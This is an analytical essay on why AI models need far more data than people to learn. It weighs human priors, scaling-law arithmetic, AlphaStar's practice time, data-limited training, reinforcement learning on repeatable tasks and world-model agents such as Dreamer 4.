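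Patel also replies that even if pretraining only makes up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should then learn new skills from as little data as an educated person does. Such a person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This argument is good for skills that developers train into the weights but weaker for learning in context, since GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

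### What people know before they start

A 2026 online essay argues in detail that most of the gap is only apparent, and Byrnes replied in the comments. Its author argues that how fast anyone learns a task depends largely on what they already know. Many of the most shocking ratios compare an adult with a network that starts from random weights and must learn that the world contains objects as well as how to do the task.

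*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. In the game, a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Players got no instructions. The researchers changed the pictures to hide familiar cues, kept the layout and rules the same, and had 120 people who had not played before try each version.

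| What the pictures hid | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 min | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 min | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces support or lead up | 4.7 min | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 min | 14.8 |
| What each object is, and which patches are objects | 7.7 min | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 min | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay.

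The learning algorithms of the time could not solve this game, so the comparison with a machine used a simpler one. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million in both versions, because it had no prior expectations about what the pictures meant. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people with ordinary pictures, and about 600 times as many with unfamiliar ones. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold in the simpler game too, they would have needed about 33,000 key presses, and the agent would have needed about 120 times as many.

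Part of that remaining factor also comes from prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning. Even in the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues gave to players, things still fell down and the left arrow key still moved the figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge evidently accounts for a factor of ten in this comparison, and perhaps much more.

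But people also acquire that knowledge quickly. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants expect objects to hold together as they move by two months of age, and that children can tell a step from a cliff by 18 months. Prior knowledge can explain why an adult learns a new game in two minutes, but it leaves open the question behind the text comparison, which is how a child learns so much about the world from so few words.

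### The learner driver

Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 6.7 million hours, or 330,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is 333 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

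The essay's author objects that the teenager has also had nearly two decades of experience with moving objects, other people and her own body. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. If all those hours count, Waymo's total is only about 70 times as large and Tesla's about 3,600 times. Patel also allows for these years and still puts the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more, which fits Tesla's figure better than Waymo's. These ratios are rough because the companies do not necessarily train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

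Byrnes agrees that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all the data Waymo has collected is unfair. As a fairer comparison, he proposes letting a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then giving it 30 hours in real cars. He says no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

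The author answers that the network in a car has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, with no room left for activations or other software. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. More data improves a network of fixed size only up to a point, and the last improvements before that point take enormous numbers of miles. The companies may therefore be using data to make up for a small network.

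This limit plausibly explains some of the miles. It doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because a network in a data center wouldn't have this limit and could practise in a simulator. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could match a human driver after about two years of varied real driving, given more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Nobody has built such a system, and two years of driving is far more than a teenager gets. The author also agreed that a few ideas about learning are still missing.

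### How much data unlimited size could save

The argument about size also applies to language models. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that the largest current models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times as large. That equivalence is very uncertain, and so are outside estimates of the size of unreleased or undocumented models. But larger models do learn more from each token, and a well-known formula roughly estimates how much more.

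In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, as part of the work that produced a model called Chinchilla. They found that the final loss roughly followed

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. The second term is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the part that comes from limited data.

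Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget a developer can make the model 1 per cent larger by giving it about 1 per cent fewer tokens. At the best split, a small change of this kind makes no difference to the loss. That requires

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

so the size term is b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. Now suppose that the developer can use as many weights as she likes. The size term shrinks to nothing, and a smaller number of tokens, D′, gives the same loss as before when

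B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

which means that

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With DeepMind's published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, unlimited model size cuts the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a graph and found that the company's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7.1. The factor depends only on a and b, so it is the same for small and frontier models.

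Patel puts the factor at about 10 and argues that scale therefore can't make up the difference. By the same formula, making a 5-trillion-weight model 20 times as large, which would bring it to the size of the brain, cuts the data it needs by a factor of about 4. Even unlimited size would reduce the lowest of the ratios above only from 50,000 to about 7,000.

This calculation assumes that the model starts at the best split, with around 20 tokens per weight. Many models use far more, because developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per weight. For this model, the corrected formula makes the size term about 2.6 times the data term, so unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 33, to some 460 billion tokens. That is still 2,300 times as many as a person takes in. The choice to save on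 running costs therefore explains some of the excess data in frontier training, but most of the gap remains.

Different exponents could in principle close the gap. If a and b were equal, both would have to be about 0.064 to cut the data needed by a factor of 50,000. Doubling the data would then reduce the data term by only 4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the corrected fit.

### How far to trust the formula

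*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Chinchilla's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

A more basic worry is that the formula adds the two terms, as if the benefit of a larger model did not depend on how much data it has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with two large sets of training runs. The formula's errors were worst where size and data were most out of balance, and a brain-sized model with a person's supply of words would be extremely unbalanced. They got better predictions from

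L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

with k between about 0.3 and 0.45 in those runs. This turns out to make little difference to the argument. Two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so k cancels and the saving is again (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With the exponents from their two full sets of runs, it comes to about 7.7 and 2.7.

Nobody has run an experiment with a ratio of tokens to weights anywhere near the brain's, which is two tokens for every million weights (200 million tokens for 100 trillion weights). Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them poorly, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. The losses in these runs were higher than the formula predicted, which suggests that adding weights to an ordinary model would save even less data than it implies.

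Even so, the corrected fit predicts a loss of 3.74 for a transformer of those proportions, with 100 trillion weights and 200 million tokens. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with about 54 million weights and 1.4 billion tokens. A model that small is far less capable than an educated adult, so either people are on a different scaling curve, as Patel concludes, or loss on web text is a poor measure of what they have learned.

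Both are probably true. By 2022, language models were better than people at guessing the next token but much worse at most intellectual work. Loss is an average over every token, including names, dates and turns of phrase, so a model can lower it by learning facts and habits of style that do little for its reasoning. The derivation shows how much less data a larger model needs to reach the same loss, but not how much it would need to reason as well as a person.

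### Training on a person's share of text

Researchers have also tried to get more out of small amounts of text, partly because the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens, the same number as Patel's estimate for a person, if computing power were unlimited.

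Kim and colleagues first trained on the same text repeatedly and used larger models. Both changes helped up to a point, then made the results worse because the models began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, which contradicts the formula, in which a larger model always helps. They restored the expected pattern by strengthening weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

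They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that combining this with stronger weight decay, and using an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, would reach a loss that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. For the best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, the ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much. A single small model trained on text from a group of eight kept most of the benefit of averaging. Their results suggest that the savings would continue at larger scales, though they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

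Data savings can be larger when measured by test scores than by loss. Kim and colleagues continued the training of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on mathematical text. Eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens scored an average of 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2 per cent. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it came from correcting a poorly chosen batch size. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the model trained on the full data did not use them.

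Slowrun, a public competition, sets a similar problem with 100 million tokens and no limit on computing power. The baseline in *q0* (2026), trained on this amount, did as well as reference models trained on a billion tokens, and the paper reports further gains. So at this scale, a better training recipe can match a simple one with a tenth of the data.

These methods need less data because they process the same text many times. Kim and colleagues trained some of their models on the same 200 million tokens 16 times, for a total of 3.2 billion. Byrnes accepts that this is useful to developers who are short of data, but thinks it is somewhat beside the point when comparing models with people. People usually take in nothing new while going over a memory, so replay takes up time they could use to learn from the world.

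Attempts to imitate childhood more closely have had mixed results. The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train language models on no more words than a child might encounter, about 100 million. Entrants who presented easy text first, as a parent or teacher might, saw little improvement.

Another idea is to give a model useful assumptions before it sees any language, much as evolution or infancy might have done for people. In early 2026 Lee and colleagues trained models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule. The rule differed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer it from the context. After training on 164 million tokens of these grids, a model with 1.6 billion weights reached a perplexity on language 5.7 per cent lower than without them. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. The essay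 on the sample efficiency gap cites this result as evidence that a model can pick up helpful assumptions without any real data.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of the improvement, at 5.4 per cent, but found that it depended on the random values from which training started. With much smaller initial values for the tokens, the models that had never seen a grid improved more than the others, and the gap closed. The paper then compared grids, nested brackets, an artificial name-lookup task and computer code with ordinary text, using the same amount of computation for each method. None of the four beat training only on natural language, even when this meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

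The synthetic training helped when Stern and colleagues added it to the language training instead of replacing part of it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models that trained first on grids or brackets reached a lower loss than the best models without this step, even after tuning the initial values. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. One reason may be catastrophic forgetting, because the models lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once they moved on to language. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not make the models significantly better at language. Good starting assumptions can therefore save some data at about the scale of a child's experience, but the ones researchers have installed so far save very little compared with a gap of 50,000 times or more.

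## Whether general intelligence requires learning at human speed

A model that needs 50,000 times as much data as a person might still do everything people do, if the data exist and somebody will pay for the training. Patel sets out much of the argument on both sides.

### Paying for training once

A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never finish. Even if she did, she could work on only one project at a time. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses this comparison to explain why the same handicap matters much less in a model. The developer pays for the training once, and people then use the result in billions of sessions. If training for a skill costs T, people use the skill in n sessions, and running a session costs c, then

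cost per session = T/n + c

Suppose it takes $50 million of experts' time and computing power to teach a model to produce polished Word files. Spread over a billion sessions, that adds 5 cents to the cost of each. If the skill is instead one company's own way of preparing reports, and it is used 1,000 times, training that costs the same amount adds $50,000 to each use.

The argument is therefore strong for work that many people do in roughly the same way. Patel thinks developers can easily add the common tasks of accountants and analysts to the training data, and he sees the AI companies' revenue as a sign of how valuable this is. But other jobs, among which he counts software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

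### Whether reinforcement learning generalises

For unfamiliar problems, the companies are relying on general skill. Patel says they hope that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach the models to work on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. Training would still be inefficient, but the model could learn quickly within a session, where users need it to.

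He considers it an open empirical question whether the skill would carry over that far, even if companies spent a trillion dollars on environments. To pass his tests, the model would have to give Lyndon Johnson advice that would serve him better than his own instincts in the 1948 Texas Senate race, or turn $100 million into SpaceX, starting in 2002.

Patel sees a hint of an answer in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. He asks how skill would carry over from office work to founding a business if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence because Amodei was talking about the length of the text.

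GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence, and they support the companies' position, although OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. They show that skill can carry over to new tasks of a kind that developers know how to build, but politics and business are much less like those tasks.

### Slow learners that look for a faster method

Patel says that for jobs full of unfamiliar problems, the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. These researchers would have to be good at only one job, and their developers could pay for an enormous amount of training for it, so they would not need to learn quickly or be generally intelligent.

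The job suits current methods well in one respect. An agent can change a training recipe, train a small model on 100 million tokens and measure the loss, as entrants in the Slowrun competition do. It can repeat this thousands of times from the same starting point. But an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one, and nobody can afford thousands of full-size training runs. A very different learning algorithm may also be too far from existing ones to find by this kind of trial and error, as Byrnes suspects.

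*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

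The effect on the speed of research is probably still small. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast. The share is also a poor guide to the kind of work agents do, because an agent can lead a lot of engineering without proposing a new way to learn. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, experience helped agents start machine-learning tasks sooner but did not make them better at improving their solutions.

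Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, considers this route impossible because research changes all the time, so a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research and therefore can't discover how to adapt. But not every advance in research requires fast learning. People have found many improvements to training by measuring one small change after another. Bouchard's argument is stronger if the missing method depends on a new concept that can't be found this way.

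### AlphaStar's years of practice

Bouchard gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Bouchard holds that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, and that a large set of slowly learned skills is not enough. The main example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II. In this video game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look.

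AlphaStar learned by imitating recorded human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Bouchard says this took 60,000 years of play. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for 23 years, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

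Published figures for AlphaStar's practice time differ widely. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives up to 200 years per agent for an earlier version, which trained for 14 days. Fortune (2019) gives 200 years for the final version, which trained for 44 days. Others give about 13,300 years.

Vinyals and colleagues give no total, but they do give the rates needed to estimate one. Each agent's training software processed about 50,000 steps a second and used all data twice, so 25,000 of those steps were new. The agents looked at the game every 0.37 seconds on average. Over 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, this gives

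25,000 × 3.8 million × 0.37 ≈ 35 billion seconds ≈ 1,100 years

for each agent. Twelve agents trained at once, for a total of about 13,400 years. Even if one counted the reused data as new, the total would be only 26,700, so the figure of 60,000 looks wrong.

| AlphaStar's practice | Compared with 23 years | Compared with 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, about 1,100 years | 48 times | 370 times |
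| All 12 agents, about 13,400 years | 570 times | 4,500 times |

The last column uses a more realistic estimate for a person. StarCraft II came out in 2010, so someone who had played it eight hours a day from the start would have had three years of practice in total by 2019. The row for one agent also seems fairer than the row for all 12, because the other agents mostly served as opponents, and we don't count the hours a human professional's opponents practise as his own. On these assumptions, AlphaStar needed several hundred times as much practice as a person, which is less than Bouchard's ratio but still very large.

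Human games also gave AlphaStar a long head start. The team first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84 per cent of players. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) gives an average of 11 minutes a game for a similar collection, and at that length the recorded games amount to about 20 years of play. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data got a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. With human data, the rating was 1,540.

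### Opponents who learn

The strategies that work in StarCraft keep changing as players invent new ones and learn to counter them. Bouchard argues that when people say a professional can play the game, they assume the player will adapt to a strategy he has never seen, perhaps after losing a few games to it. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed during its matches. Bouchard expects such a system to do well in a best-of-five match played in one sitting but to lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few Grandmasters kept meeting it and learned how it played.

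Nobody has properly tested how well human opponents could learn to exploit AlphaStar over repeated play. It played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not measure this directly. The professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost 5–0 to an earlier version and then won a further game. But he won that game against a different opponent, a prototype with a more restricted view of the map and only seven days of training, so his win is weak evidence that he had learned AlphaStar's habits.

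A smaller episode fits Bouchard's argument better. A few weeks before the ranked games, the game's publisher changed some of the seven maps in use. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, the team had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set. This was within the rules, since human players may also leave out some maps, but a professional could have started practising on the new ones the same day.

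Instead of having its agents adapt to changes, DeepMind prepared them in advance. It trained some agents only to find weaknesses in the main ones, which then had to learn to defend themselves. In a smaller experiment, adding these opponents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding others that looked for weaknesses in the whole group of agents raised it to 1,824. This method works when a program can generate the surprises, but not when they come from outside, as a new map or tax law does.

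AlphaStar is also a poor guide to the systems of 2026. It had 139 million weights, about one 2,700th as many as the K2 Team's largest model, and learned only from StarCraft. It could not carry anything over from one game to the next. A language model can keep notes on an opponent, so fixed weights no longer rule out adaptation. However, the measured benefit is sometimes small. On Continual Learning Bench's poker task, Claude Code achieved only 7 per cent of the possible improvement.

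### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel argues for fast learning on the grounds that reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can repeat from the same starting point and whose results can be checked. Many tasks meet only one of these conditions.

| Task | Is there a clear check on success? | Can 1,000 copies start from the same point? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
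| Ordering an item from a live shopping site | Yes, within minutes | No |
| Writing a good novel | No | Yes |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Winning an election | Yes, after months | No |

Patel uses this distinction to explain why models have been slower to learn to operate computers than to write code. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, but this currently takes a lot of human work. He expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves. He also mentions possible causes such as the lack of good visual data in pretraining and the amount of context that video uses.

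Test scores for computer use have risen quickly, though. In the 15 months of progress that Amodei described, models' scores on OSWorld rose from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent. The test's designers found in 2024 that people complete about 72 per cent of the tasks. But OSWorld runs on virtual machines that software can reset after each attempt. The scores are therefore evidence against Patel's claim that progress is slow, but they are consistent with his explanation, since models improved quickly on a version of the task that they could repeat. They don't show how well an agent copes with a live website that changes or blocks it.

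Some simple statistics show how much repetition can matter. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a new way of arguing wins 55 per cent of cases instead of 50, and learns only from who wins. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she needs about

2.8² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

cases argued each way. At 20 cases a year, this would take 156 years. A thousand copies of a model could get through as many attempts in a simulator in an afternoon, and they would need fewer, because every attempt would start from the same facts.

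A human lawyer learns far more from each case than one bit about who won, because she notices which question made the judge frown and which witness lost the jury. Patel concludes that a model would also have to learn from scarce, ambiguous experience of this kind, because many fields have no other data. Bouchard adds that some work leaves few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for confidentiality, and important negotiations happen in private.

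One reply to this argument is that models have already read the history of thousands of trials and elections. Another is that a model in wide use could take part in thousands more, each different, without replaying any of them. AlphaStar reached the top 16 per cent of players by imitating recorded games alone, but it had nearly a million of them, and it needed to play for itself to reach the top 0.2 per cent. A court record also leaves out what would have happened if the lawyer had argued differently.

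The other reply is that Patel's standard is very high. Hardly anyone could have built SpaceX or outmanoeuvred Johnson, so a model that couldn't do these things might still have human-level intelligence. His argument is more convincing for ordinary cases, such as a manager who learns from three difficult conversations how to handle a particular team.

### New results in mathematics

Bouchard claimed in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, even though the models had been trained on nearly everything written and had answered billions of prompts. Bouchard doubted that even a million times as much data and computing power would change this.

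On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. One contains a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, has no zeros. Another contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties.

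Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that nobody had proved it before. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to read them. The total of 722 therefore counts claimed results, some of which may be wrong or already known.

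Bouchard's claim was so broad that one confirmed case would refute it, and at least one of the formally proved results is likely to be both correct and new. One could still defend part of the claim by distinguishing new results from new ideas, since a model may prove a new theorem by combining known techniques. Byrnes has something like this in mind when he asks for useful new concepts, and a Lean proof can't show whether a manuscript contains one.

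Patel would expect progress in a field like mathematics, where a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and a program can check the proofs, so these results don't count against him. They show that a system can do original work without learning as efficiently as people, at least where it can practise this much, but they are weak evidence of whether the same system could run a campaign.

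Bouchard's follow-up, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, goes further and denies that language models have made any progress on data efficiency or generalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent, because the score depends on how few moves a model needs in a game it has not seen. Bouchard's case is stronger for data efficiency during training. Patel is also unsure whether this has improved much in recent years, and suspects that most of the gains came from more and better data.

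### Disagreements about facts and about words

Evidence can't settle part of this dispute, because people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI. For example, a system might do every present job as well as a person but be unable to pick up changes as it works. Whenever a job changed, its developer would collect data from thousands of workplaces and retrain it overnight. This system is an AGI under the definition based on range of tasks but not under Chollet's or Bouchard's, although employers would have just as much reason to use it whichever definition they accepted.

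Whether anyone could build such a system is a factual question that depends on how much data each change in a job produces. Suppose a new regulation leads to 40 cases in its first year. A person learns to apply it after five, and a model needs 500. Retraining the model overnight wouldn't help, because 500 cases don't exist yet. The model would fail at a job that people can do, so it would also fail to meet the definition based on range of tasks. It would meet that definition if it could learn the regulation from five cases in its context, however inefficiently it had learned everything else.

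"Learning speed" may also be too broad a term. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of an ARC puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard math problem are basically the same skill. Results from 2026 suggest they are not, at least in models. Astra discovers the rules of a small game in about as few moves as a person, but no published test shows a model settling into a job as quickly as a new employee.

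## What a method would need to learn as fast as people do

Byrnes's comparison with learner drivers can serve as a test of human-like learning. After the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours in real cars, a general algorithm not designed for driving would have to drive as well as a person.

The driving practice would make up less than 0.03 per cent of the learner's waking experience. For the result to be meaningful, the developer would have to follow some rules that Byrnes does not state. The 18 years could include the view from a passenger seat, but not thousands of hours of recorded steering and braking. A thousand cars practising for 30 hours each would also break the rules, because together they would collect 30,000 hours of driving. The same algorithm should also be able to learn another skill afterwards, such as welding, without a redesign. Practising in imagination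 between lessons seems fair, because the test limits only data, not computation.

### What the test demands

A learner driver may meet an icy road only once in 30 hours of driving and need to remember the lesson next winter, so a method has to learn quickly and retain what it learns. Children can do this with words. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at one can often use the word from then on, probably because she already distinguishes animals from other things and only needs a label. Language models mostly either learn quickly or retain what they learn, though Doc-to-LoRA and SEAL partly combine the two.

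Learning to drive also doesn't make a teenager worse at reading or cycling. One likely reason is that the brain reactivates recent experience during sleep, often in new combinations, which researchers link to forming long-term memories. But a good learner only needs to keep what is still useful, and people do lose some abilities. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites evidence that infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months but not at nine.

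Besides mixing in old data, developers of neural networks can protect old skills by making important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Hou and colleagues survey, trains a network on a new task by minimising

L(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 1.25 if F is 10 but only 0.0125 if F is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mainly with weights that the old one hardly used. After many tasks, few such weights may be left.

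Learner drivers get feedback rarely and often late. They may have one near miss in a month, and they can't repeat it to try something different. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly relies on tasks that a thousand copies of the model can repeat. Animals seem to learn more from a single event. Dupoux and colleagues describe how rats, after receiving a reward, reactivate the brain cells that represent the places they have just visited, sometimes in reverse order. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, shows why reverse order could help. Suppose a path has ten places with a reward at the end, and each update copies the value of the next place back to the one before. In forward order, information about the reward moves back one place per pass, so it takes ten passes to reach the start, while in reverse order it takes one.

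A learner with so little practice must also choose well what to practise. Someone who steers confidently but cannot park should practise parking. Infants do something similar when they look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex, and older children ask for help when they notice that they don't understand. For language models, engineers usually decide what data to collect, what to filter out and in what order to train on the rest. Software can do parts of this. For example, prioritised experience replay trains an agent more often on past moves whose results it predicted badly.

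Driving also requires planning at several time scales. A half-hour journey at 20 decisions a second involves 36,000 decisions. Rather than plan each one in advance, a driver decides to leave the motorway at the third exit and works out the steering when she gets there. Researchers call this temporal abstraction. A commenter on the online essay about the sample-efficiency gap considered it crucial to how people learn from little data, and knew of few learned world models that could plan this way. Language models have an advantage here because a sentence can describe an action that takes a second or a year.

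Finally, people begin with useful assumptions and drives. A newborn's preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a light background, according to Dupoux and colleagues. A rule this simple would take little space in the genome, yet it directs a great deal of later learning. Poor eyesight and muscles that move together may also help at first by giving a baby less to deal with. A language model starts from random weights and has to get its assumptions from pretraining. In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues instead built ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. This suggests that good assumptions account for much of the speed with which people learn such games, but the program did not have to learn those assumptions.

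These requirements overlap with the three features of "real" continual learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. But a system could pass the driving test without inventing anything, because the test measures how fast it learns a skill that people already have.

### Practising inside a learned world

Model-based reinforcement learning deals most directly with the shortage of real experience, because the agent can practise in its own predictions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) to train Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft. To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must first gather wood and stone, make tools, and mine and smelt iron. Getting one takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

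Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing a game, without playing it during training. It first learned a world model, which predicts the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete one of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. In the last stage, the agent chose its own actions, starting from moments in the recordings, and the world model generated what would happen next. Reinforcement learning made actions more probable if they led to better results than the agent had predicted.

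These imagined sequences are short, so the agent also has to estimate the rewards that would come later. The software works backwards through each sequence and calculates

R(t) = r(t) + γ · [(1 − λ) · v(t) + λ · R(t+1)]

where r is the predicted reward, v is the agent's estimate of future reward, λ sets how much to rely on the rest of the sequence instead of that estimate, and γ, the discount factor, is 0.997. A reward n steps away counts for 0.997ⁿ of its value. At 20 steps a second, it counts for half after about 12 seconds and less than 3 per cent after a minute. A diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The agent reached diamonds only because Hafner and colleagues gave it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. People had therefore already done the long-range planning.

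The trained agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, but found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. It did much better than earlier agents that learned only from recordings. The strongest of these, from OpenAI, had used 270,000 hours of web video and rarely got beyond making sticks. Practice in imagination beat imitation alone, by a larger margin on the harder steps. So the agent can improve on its recordings without new experience, but it is far less reliable than an experienced player.

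Another experiment is closer to the driving test. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the Minecraft video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, the model got 85 and 100 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions. With only 10 hours, it got 53 and 75 per cent. When they provided actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, the model could also predict the effects of actions fairly well in two other worlds, one underground and one alien, that it had seen only in video without actions. This is similar to a teenager who has watched other people drive for years and learns in a few lessons what the pedals do. But the experiment measured predictions, not skill at playing, and all the video came from one game.

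The world model's memory also covers only the last 9.6 seconds. That is six times as long as the best earlier Minecraft model's, but a driver with so short a memory would forget a cyclist seconds after overtaking them. The experiments also don't show whether Dreamer 4 could keep learning after training, or learn another game without losing its ability to play Minecraft.

An earlier Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing, without human recordings. It took 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, with simplified controls that made crafting easier. Larger versions of the agent learned more from the same amount of data, which supports the view that size explains part of the human advantage.

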